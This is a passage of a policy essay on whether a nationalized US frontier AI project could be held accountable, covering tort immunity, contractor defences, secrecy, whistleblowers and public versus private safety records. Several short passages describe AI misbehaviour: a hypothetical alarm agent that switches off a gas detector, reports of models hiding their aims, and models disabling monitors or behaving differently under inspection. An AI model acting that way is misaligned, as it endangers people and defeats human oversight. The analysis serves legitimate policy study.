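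The Act has a large exception for "discretionary functions", which applies even when officials abuse their discretion. Courts use a two-step test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988):

1. **Did the official have a choice?** If a law, regulation or policy required a specific action and the official didn't take it, the exception doesn't apply.
2. **Was it a policy choice?** If the official had to weigh things like safety, cost and national security, the exception blocks the suit, however careless the decision was.

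In *Berkovitz*, a baby caught polio from a vaccine. The family could sue because they alleged officials had licensed it without the test data the rules required. If the rules had told officials only to protect public health, the family would probably have lost.

### The Nevada fallout case

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. In 1979 people living downwind sued the government. The case grew to include nearly 1,200 plaintiffs and some 500 deaths and injuries. The trial judge chose 24 claims as test cases and heard 98 witnesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's ruling in *Allen v. United States* (1984). He found for the government on 14 claims and for the victims on nine, and left one open.

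The judge found serious faults in how the Commission had protected the public. Staff monitored radiation in nearby towns at random, gave radiation badges to only some residents, and decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

In April 1987 a federal appeals court reversed all nine awards. Judge Logan explained in *Allen v. United States* (1987) that Congress had told the Commission to protect health but had let it decide how. The victims couldn't name any specific instruction that staff had broken. Logan accepted that the government could probably have made better plans, but held that negligence was irrelevant when officials were using their discretion. A second judge agreed that precedent required this result, but complained that the precedent made the Act "largely a false promise" except for minor accidents. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

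Congress then provided the compensation that the courts had refused. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, it apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in listed counties during the tests and later developed certain cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, which would have been very hard in court. By 2024 the programme had paid about $2.6 billion to some 41,000 people, including uranium miners. It stopped taking claims that year, but in 2025 Congress revived it and raised the payments to $100,000.

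This was probably more generous than a series of trials would have been. But the first payments came about 40 years after the first Nevada test, too late to influence the officials who had decided not to test the milk.

### Contractors

The government might hire a contractor to run a state AI project, as it does for most national laboratories. Contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity, but they have their own defence.

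The government contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash at sea, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for the design of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The justices reasoned that since the government can't be sued for choosing a design, victims shouldn't be able to sue the company that followed its instructions.

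Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings in 2026 limited this kind of protection. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) concerned a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a contractor, which the Army blamed for supervising him badly. The Court voted six to three to let a wounded soldier's suit continue, because a contractor can't use the government's protection for conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised. In a case about a detention company, the Court ruled that a related defence doesn't spare a contractor from trial, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026).

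Congress can restore the protection, as it has done before. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) points to the law on atomic testing as a model. Victims of the bomb tests had sued the University of California and other contractors to get around the government's immunity. In 1984, while those suits were pending, Congress made the United States the only possible defendant. *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987) upheld that law. The court then dismissed the claims, partly because the discretionary-function exception preserved the government's immunity.

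The contractors had little money at stake because, as the Justice Department told Congress, the government reimbursed them for any liability, including their legal costs. The government also covered contractors' liability at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado. In *McKay v. United States* (1983), an appeals court ruled that the government and two contractors could be liable under state law for contaminating nearby land, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary. Another group of neighbours sued the contractors in 1990 and settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the Energy Department reimbursed. So victims of a government programme can win compensation, but in this case it took 26 years and the money came from taxpayers.

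### Secret evidence

Victims who get past these defences may still not get the evidence they need. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to give it even to the judge, saying its release would endanger national security.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force and established the modern state secrets privilege. A department head must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. A judge then decides whether disclosing the evidence would pose a reasonable danger to national security, sometimes without examining it. If the case can't go on without the secret evidence, the judge dismisses it. The government can also claim the privilege in a suit against a private company.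 In 2010, such a claim ended a case against a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights that took CIA prisoners to be tortured.

The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. In 2000 one engineer's daughter found the declassified accident report for sale online. The report contained no details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that officials might honestly have feared that details about the B-29 would help an enemy.

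The discretionary-function exception does not apply when officials fail to follow a specific order. A victim of a classified AI project would have to prove that officials broke a specific rule, and the only proof might be in a document the government could withhold.

### One accident, three defendants

Suppose an AI agent manages the alarms at a chemical plant. It learns that operators dislike false alarms and switches off a sensitive gas detector. Twelve people living nearby then die in a leak. The developer's testers had seen the agent switch off detectors in one of 200 trials, but managers released it without a warning.

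If the developer is a company, the families can sue in state court and demand the test results, which would be strong evidence that the managers knew of the danger. The company might answer that the plant should have kept an independent alarm, and a jury could divide the blame. The company would have good reason to settle, and might ask the families to keep the evidence confidential as a condition. The public could then learn less than it would have from a trial, even one the families lost.

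If the developer is a federal agency, the families must first ask the agency for payment and give it up to six months to respond. They can then sue, but the agency will argue that its managers weighed a rare fault against the benefits of an early release. As in *Allen*, a judge would probably call this a policy choice and dismiss the case. The families would have a much better chance if a regulation had forbidden the release of any model that interfered with safety alarms.

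A university that developed the agent while running a federal laboratory has a strong defence if officials approved the precise design and knew about the test result, but that defence fails if the university hid the result.

| | Company | Federal agency | Contractor running a federal laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Usually a jury | A judge | Usually a jury, unless Congress makes the government the defendant |
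| **Main defence** | It took reasonable care, or the plant was to blame | The release was a policy choice | The government approved the design and knew the danger |
| **Punitive damages** | Possible | None | Possible |
| **Who pays** | The company and its insurers | The Treasury | Often the Treasury, through reimbursement |

A nationalized lab wouldn't necessarily be in the second column. Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned electricity company, as a corporation that people can sue. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception doesn't protect the TVA, after a power line it was raising from a river injured a man in a boat. A government-owned lab with a similar charter could face much the same suits that OpenAI faces now. In test cases (a) and (b), the passive shareholding and the voting stake, the labs would remain companies and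 the families could sue them as before.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff at frontier labs who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers, and can sue if the company punishes them for it. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

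SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press, and engineers outside the safety teams must rely on general employment law. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect some people who speak publicly when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers across the United States. But Congress had still not regulated AI by mid-November 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

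Employees of a classified project could take complaints to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. Under a 1998 law covering intelligence agencies, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

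In 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed. They received it within about six weeks, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. The procedure can therefore work even against a president, although Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

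Cleared staff also risk losing their clearances, and courts generally refuse to review decisions to revoke them. An employee dismissed by Anthropic can now apply to Google, but if all frontier development took place in a classified project, a researcher who lost their clearance couldn't do frontier work anywhere.

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give information about national defence to someone who isn't entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison on each count. Courts have not accepted public interest as a defence. Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official, complained through official channels about a wasteful surveillance programme and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten crimes in 2010. The case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a minor offence, but he had lost his career. Staff at private labs who do classified work for the military already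 face the same law, and consolidation could extend it to thousands more.

### What reporters can publish

Reporters have more protection than their sources. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. But the government can pursue the people who talk to reporters, and sometimes searches reporters to find them. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter and took her phone and computers while investigating a government contractor suspected of mishandling classified files. A company looking for a leaker can search its own systems, but it has no power to search a journalist's home.

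Leaks have still changed secret programmes. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the National Security Agency's surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had monitored them. Four months later, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Snowden now lives in Russia and faces prosecution if he returns. Someone would probably leak information about a state AI project too, but only if they were willing to risk similar consequences.

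### The pressure on labs in 2026

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make executives testify. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC's powers cover businesses, so it couldn't send the same demands to a federal agency.

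The FTC may be a less independent check than it looks. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately. Anthropic has warned investors that its views on AI safety could lead to investigations or selective enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. An administration that wanted to punish a company for its opinions could cite a real safety incident as the reason. Regulated competition would have the same weakness unless Congress protected the regulator from the president.

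The broadest lawsuit so far came on 12 November in San Francisco, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and say five practices are unlawful, including developing AGI and using AI systems to improve themselves. They quote warnings from the companies' own executives as evidence.

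According to Swenson, the nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. This argument resembles California's legal definition of a nuisance, which courts have applied to polluting factories. To show that they have a right to sue, the nonprofits say the threat from new models has forced them to divert money and staff from other work. The companies will probably answer that a judge shouldn't set national AI policy and that most of the harm hasn't happened. The request to freeze an entire industry is unlikely to succeed, but even a partial success could give the nonprofits access to internal safety documents.

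State law can't stop a federal project in this way. The nonprofits would have to sue in federal court and show that an agency had broken a federal law or acted without a reasonable explanation. Such suits can succeed, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows, but they are much harder to win when no statute limits what the agency may build.

Anthropic also disclosed risks in the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which it published on 26 October. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them before. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its models had become better at hiding their aims, which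 might reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

Securities law gives the company a reason to be frank. If a prospectus leaves out an important fact, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But the same law rewards a company for describing a danger, whether or not the company reduces it, because investors who have read that AI might cause a catastrophe can hardly complain later that they didn't know. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

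Shareholders will also have little power to act on what they read. The founders will control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust will choose most of the directors. But a state project would have no investors to warn. Congress could require it to publish a similar list of risks, but nobody could sue it for leaving something out unless Congress also allowed such lawsuits.

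### Harms too large for a lawsuit

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the lab can lose at most its whole value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. A lab that cared only about money would refuse to spend $20 billion on removing the danger, even though this would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Insurance doesn't make up the difference, since Anthropic says in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

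The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. In the chemical plant example, a jury would consider both the twelve deaths and how many people the same fault could have killed. Courts would have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and in most states the legislature or the courts would have to change the rules on punitive damages.

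The Treasury could cover the damages from a larger disaster than any company could. But awards against the government usually come from a central fund, so the agency responsible keeps its budget and its managers lose nothing. Damages therefore deter officials less than they deter companies.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The *Allen* case lasted more than eight years, long enough for several generations of models to appear. Judges can act faster when they issue orders instead of awarding damages. Lin, for example, struck down the designation of Anthropic less than six months after Hegseth signed it.

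No verdict appears to have made a frontier lab stop training a model or redesign one for safety reasons, but lawsuits have changed products without a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide. The controls affect how teenagers use a finished chatbot, and the suit did not challenge the company's plans for more powerful models. The threat of liability may make labs more careful in ways that outsiders can't see, although Coxon and Amodei both describe competition as the stronger force.

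### What binds an agency

Supporters of a state project can point to controls that companies like OpenAI don't face. Congress decides an agency's budget every year and can order it to stop work. Inspectors general can read its internal files, and the Government Accountability Office audits it for Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so a state project would face some hostile committees.

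These controls are weaker when the president resists them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Congress can already summon private companies and demand their documents, so what it would mainly gain with a government project is control of the budget. Members may hesitate to cut off funding for a project that they believe is keeping the country ahead of China.

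Congress could also let victims sue a state project. When the government rushed out a swine flu vaccine in 1976, manufacturers feared lawsuits, so Congress made the United States the defendant. Unlike the atomic testing law, the vaccine law let victims bring any claim they could have brought against the manufacturers, and it set aside the discretionary-function exception for those claims. The government paid tens of millions of dollars to people who had become ill. The law founding a civilian laboratory, case (c), could include the same terms, along with specific safety duties and protection for staff who speak publicly. These terms would do less for victims of a classified project, case (d), because the government could still withhold the documents they needed to prove their claims.

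## Whether governments run dangerous technology more safely

Oversight by courts, auditors and budget committees would matter less if officials could run a frontier project safely without it. Opponents of consolidation doubt that officials could. They argue that the state lacks the skill to train and control frontier models, and that even a skilled operator regulates itself badly because the people who judge its safety also want it to meet its targets.

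Staff numbers, pay and budgets are relevant to a government's skill, while the records of public and private operators doing similar work are relevant to self-regulation. A government could also solve one problem but not the other, for example by hiring the best engineers in the country but letting nobody inspect their work.

### How regulators treat public facilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether public facilities obey environmental rules as well as private ones. They expected public facilities to do worse. A company that has to install a filter can usually raise its prices to pay for it, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A regulator can also fine a company heavily or take away its licence, but a fine on a city's water department falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the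 department would leave them without water.

Public managers can also ask friendly legislators for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then won an exemption from Congress.

Konisky and Teodoro's sample covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They chose these industries because public and private facilities in them do much the same work. They adjusted for facility size, past violations, local poverty, state and year, among other factors.

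| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more violations |
| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely |
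| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

The first two differences are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules and about 5% had serious violations, so public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each rate. The testing failures are probably the most telling result, because a utility's managers decide whether staff take samples on time but can't always help having a polluted river.

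When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air sample to many other industries, public facilities still did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the study is indirect evidence about a national AI project.

All of these facilities had an outside regulator, so the study tests how well outside regulation works on public bodies, not how well they regulate themselves. It implies that an inspector would probably have less power over a state AI project than over OpenAI. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had gone further in 1977, concluding that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible". Konisky was less pessimistic, saying in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private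 to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatization was one possible solution, but that governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its weapons plants

The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard American example of an agency with conflicting duties. A 1954 law required it to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. According to the historian J. Samuel Walker, it was the agency mainly responsible for protecting the public from civilian nuclear hazards until 1975. It also made the country's nuclear weapons throughout that time.

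The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks in a reactor, backup systems must flood the core with water before the fuel melts. Small-scale tests at the Commission's Idaho laboratory in 1970 suggested that the water might not reach the core. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the Commission's own experts doubted its cooling rules and that it had discouraged them from saying so. Meanwhile, the division that controlled safety research had been favouring a new type of reactor over the ones companies were already building.

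In 1974 Congress voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of civilian reactors early the next year, and another agency, soon absorbed into the new Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons plants.

The split therefore gave civilian reactors a separate regulator but left the weapons plants to regulate themselves. These plants had some of the worst safety records in the nuclear industry. In December 1949, staff at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test methods for detecting Soviet plants. By comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released roughly 15 to 20 curies of iodine. People living downwind of Hanford didn't learn of the 1949 release until 1986. No outside regulator oversaw the managers who approved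 the release or those who hid the radiation experiments.

Fires in 1957 and 1969 burned plutonium inside buildings at Rocky Flats, a plant that shaped plutonium for bombs. The Department of Energy argued for years that the main federal law on hazardous waste didn't apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court rejected that view in 1984. In 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor that ran the plant pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the department. That year the Supreme Court also ruled that states couldn't fine the department for its past violations, and Congress had to change the law to allow states to impose such fines for hazardous waste.

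Outside regulators have slowly improved matters since. In 2016, Washington state asked a federal judge to make the department and its contractor protect Hanford workers from chemical vapours, the safety magazine ISHN reported. The state could at least go to court, which nobody outside the programme could have done in 1949.

Private ownership did not protect workers when the government was the customer and the work was secret. In *Forgotten Exposures*, Makhijani, Franke and Zerriffi (2000) estimated radiation doses at three privately owned factories that processed uranium for weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. Working conditions were very poor, and many workers received far more radiation than the standards of the time allowed. Hanford, Rocky Flats and these factories had different owners, but all were rushing to supply bombs without an independent inspector. A classified AI project, test case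 (d), would probably also be rushed and lack an independent inspector.

A government can also mix promotion with regulation while leaving the labs private. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would both promote AI research and monitor safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had similar duties since 1957, but it doesn't run power stations or make bombs. The conflict between promoting and regulating a technology is worst when the regulator also operates it and needs it to succeed.

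### Profit and reactor safety

Supporters of a state project could accept all this and still argue that the profit motive is worse for safety than bureaucracy. The sale of American nuclear plants from the late 1990s partly tests that claim. About half the country's reactors passed from utilities with government-regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

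Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the plants were sold, even though they also ran more, raising their output by 10 percentage points, or over 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The study compared the change in safety at these plants with the change over the same years at plants that weren't sold, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. The measures included unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation.

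Hausman suggests that the new owners were careful because accidents were expensive. A reactor costs little to run once built, so every day of a shutdown loses a lot of revenue. A regulated utility had less to lose because it could recover most of its costs through the prices officials set.

The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The evidence that profit made these reactors safer is weak, but neither analysis found that profit made them more dangerous.

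This research provides little evidence about state ownership. Most of the plants that weren't sold also belonged to private companies, so it mainly compares two kinds of private owner. The NRC could shut down any plant in either group, and Hausman thinks the result depends on that power. She also warns that the data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that an owner whose plant was about to close might skip repairs. A lab that was running out of money might be similarly tempted.

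Hausman's explanation also fits AI poorly. A reactor that malfunctions stops, and its owner loses money at once, but a model that hides its aims can keep earning money until it does something terrible.

Evidence from other industries is less favourable to the market. A review of deregulation in aviation, railways and British nuclear power, published by the NRC, concluded that deregulated industries can have a reasonable safety record. But it found some harm to safety in all three, partly because of financial pressure, job cuts and greater use of contractors. It also attributed harm to clashes of safety culture after companies merged. Combining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably cause the same difficulty.

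*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of how the NRC and its predecessor licensed reactors, bears more directly on outside review. It reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to approve later had fewer reportable safety events. This is only a correlation, although it survives many statistical controls. Regulators may have found faults during the longer reviews, or those reactors may have differed in some way the controls missed.

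French and American nuclear power offer a rare comparison between one national operator and many competing ones, though only for reliability. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, describes earlier research that found French reactors more reliable than American ones and credited standard designs and a single national company that could pass lessons from one site to another. But from 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available to run 92% of the time and French ones only 73%. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, link part of the American improvement to deregulation, but also to mergers that left three companies with a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Merging operators can therefore help them learn, whoever owns them, although the French advantage didn't last.

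Accident records don't settle the question either. Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, attributes possible deaths to four reactor accidents. Three of the reactors were state-run (Windscale in Britain, Chernobyl, and an Army test reactor in Idaho), and Three Mile Island was private. But Windscale made plutonium and the Idaho reactor was experimental, so neither was doing the work of an ordinary power station. In 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima, a privately owned plant. Its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both regulated and promoted it.

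### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor program is the best counterexample to the view that governments run dangerous technology badly. The Navy's first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. The Navy says its ships have since run reactors for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone. Crews in their twenties run many of these reactors aboard warships.

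The US Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 with 129 people aboard and *Scorpion* in 1968 with 99. It doesn't attribute either loss to a reactor accident, but investigators concluded that a leak on *Thresher* probably caused an electrical fault that shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to climb. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster. The shutdown is a precedent for Judge Katsas's worry about overcautious AI failing in battle.

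Because reactor accidents are rare, even this record proves less than it seems to. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years with one meltdown at a large power station, Three Mile Island. At a rate of one accident per 4,500 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about 1.6 accidents on average in 7,000 reactor-years, with about a 21% chance of none. Counting Fermi 1, a small commercial demonstration reactor where some fuel melted in 1966, lowers that chance to about 4%. So the Navy was probably safer than the commercial industry, but luck could explain the difference. Naval reactors are also smaller and often run at low power.

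State ownership can't explain the American Navy's success with reactors, because other state-owned reactors had fatal accidents. In 1961 an explosion in the US Army's Idaho reactor killed three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including a leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 that killed eight sailors within weeks and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. Nearly all of these reactors belonged to armed forces competing in the Cold War.

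Most accounts credit Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme from 1949 to 1982, and the organisation he built, known as Naval Reactors. Its main practices are:

- **One office answers for everything.** Naval Reactors controls each reactor from design to disposal, and its director serves an eight-year term. A captain answers to the fleet for the mission and to Naval Reactors for the safety of the plant.
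- **Operators have to prove their skill.** They study for months and then train on working reactors before joining a ship. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself.
- **Examiners can stop a ship.** Boards of experienced officers regularly test each crew, and a crew that fails can't run its reactor until it has retrained.
- **Small faults reach the top.** Captains report minor problems to headquarters, and resident inspectors at shipyards and laboratories report to the director without going through local managers.
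- **Designs change slowly.** The Navy tried liquid sodium as a coolant in one early submarine, had trouble with leaks and went back to water.

Naval Reactors largely regulates itself, so it counts against the claim that self-regulation always fails. It asks the NRC to review new designs but doesn't need a licence. It avoided the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest partly by separating the people who certify a reactor from the fleet commanders who want the ship at sea.

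The system still depends on honest reports. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it dismissed at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme for cheating on exams at a training site. The Navy caught these failures itself, but outsiders cannot know what it missed.

### Which naval practices would suit AI

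A state AI project could copy the separate line of authority. Safety examiners would report to a director with a fixed term, and the officials waiting for a new model couldn't overrule them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a merged project. Staff would have to show at formal checkpoints that the next stage was safe. Either technical staff or senior leaders could call an emergency pause, much as a reactor operator can shut down a plant without an admiral's approval.

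The practice of reporting small faults would also transfer well to AI. If a model disabled a monitoring tool in one test out of a thousand, staff would report it to headquarters, which would check every other model. A single project could do this more easily than several competing labs. But a regulator could require companies to share such reports, as American airlines and pilots already do through voluntary programmes.

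The slow pace of naval design would be much harder to copy. Rickover's engineers could refine a familiar type of reactor for decades because the Navy wanted reliable power from it. A state AI project would aim to make each model more capable than the last, and old safety tests become unreliable as models grow more capable. A model, unlike a reactor, might also behave differently during an inspection. A project that followed the Navy's example would use the same models for years and rarely approve new ones. Officials who had merged the labs to beat China would be unlikely to allow that.

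Rickover's methods didn't work everywhere, even within nuclear power. Milton Shaw, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor research during the dispute over emergency cooling, had worked for Rickover and brought the same strict discipline to the national laboratories. Many scientists there felt that Shaw ignored their advice on safety. Central control had worked well for building a reactor whose design was largely settled, but it was less suited to finding out what engineers didn't yet know, which is closer to what alignment research has to do.

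The Navy's example therefore supports a civilian laboratory, case (c), with strong internal examiners and no orders to race. It gives less support to a classified crash programme, even though the naval programme was military and partly secret.

### Whether the state has the skill

The US government has far fewer people who understand frontier models than people who understand nuclear reactors. Its main office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models, raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's $10 million in six months.

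Pay is a large part of the problem. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. A few special hiring programmes pay more than the normal federal scale, but still far less than OpenAI.

Britain has done better with similar limits. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised research jobs at up to £145,000. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some excellent researchers will evidently accept much lower pay for public work they consider important.

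However, the institute tests models that others have built, which is a different job from training one. Publicly funded developers remain far behind the leading companies. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can train models. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the largest Swiss model in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and is useful and unusually open, but it was never a frontier system. Governments also have less hardware suited to AI. El Capitan, the American weapons laboratories' most powerful supercomputer, has about 44,000 AI-capable chips, while xAI had about 200,000 at its Memphis site in 2025.

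So the claim about skill is true of the current government, but it is also a problem for opponents of consolidation who prefer regulated competition. A regulator with 40 experts is too small to run several companies with thousands of engineers, and it is also too small to judge their safety claims. Opponents can reply that inspectors need fewer people than developers do. The British institute shows that a government can build a respectable testing body in about two years, while nobody has yet built a frontier lab inside a civil service. This reply works only if Congress pays for such a body, and $10 million is far too little.

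### Keeping the labs' staff

Supporters of a state project reply that the government wouldn't need to find new experts because it could keep the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as it did with the scientists at its national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. The government owns the site and sets the mission, while a university or company employs the staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos this way from 1943 to 2006. Naval Reactors also relies on contractor-run laboratories for its designs.

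Government contractors can pay their employees more than civil-service salaries. On most contracts, the government reimburses an employee's pay only up to a yearly limit, which was $646,000 in 2024, but an agency can make exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. A contractor-run AI laboratory could therefore offer several times a federal salary, although few researchers would earn as much as they might from shares in a private lab.

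Schneier and Sanders would give up this advantage. They want pay at the new public labs to match the civil service, and say that employees who dislike it can go elsewhere. Many employees might stay after the market collapse that Schneier and Sanders have in mind, because their shares would be worth little. But if the government took over a successful lab, the same policy could drive away most of its staff.

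Having a contractor run a dangerous facility has its own weaknesses. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos, which a contractor ran for the Department of Energy, had packed it with the wrong absorbent material. The store closed for almost three years. The department withheld about 90% of the contractor's fee for that year, a more serious penalty than most public agencies ever face. But the department was also responsible for overseeing the laboratory and had failed to notice the problem.

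Nobody knows how many people would leave a nationalized lab. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board brought him back within days. A government that replaced a popular chief executive could face a similar revolt. But threats don't always turn into departures. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a military drone project, but only about a dozen are known to have resigned over it. If the state merged every leading lab, researchers who wanted to do frontier work in the United States would have nowhere else to work.

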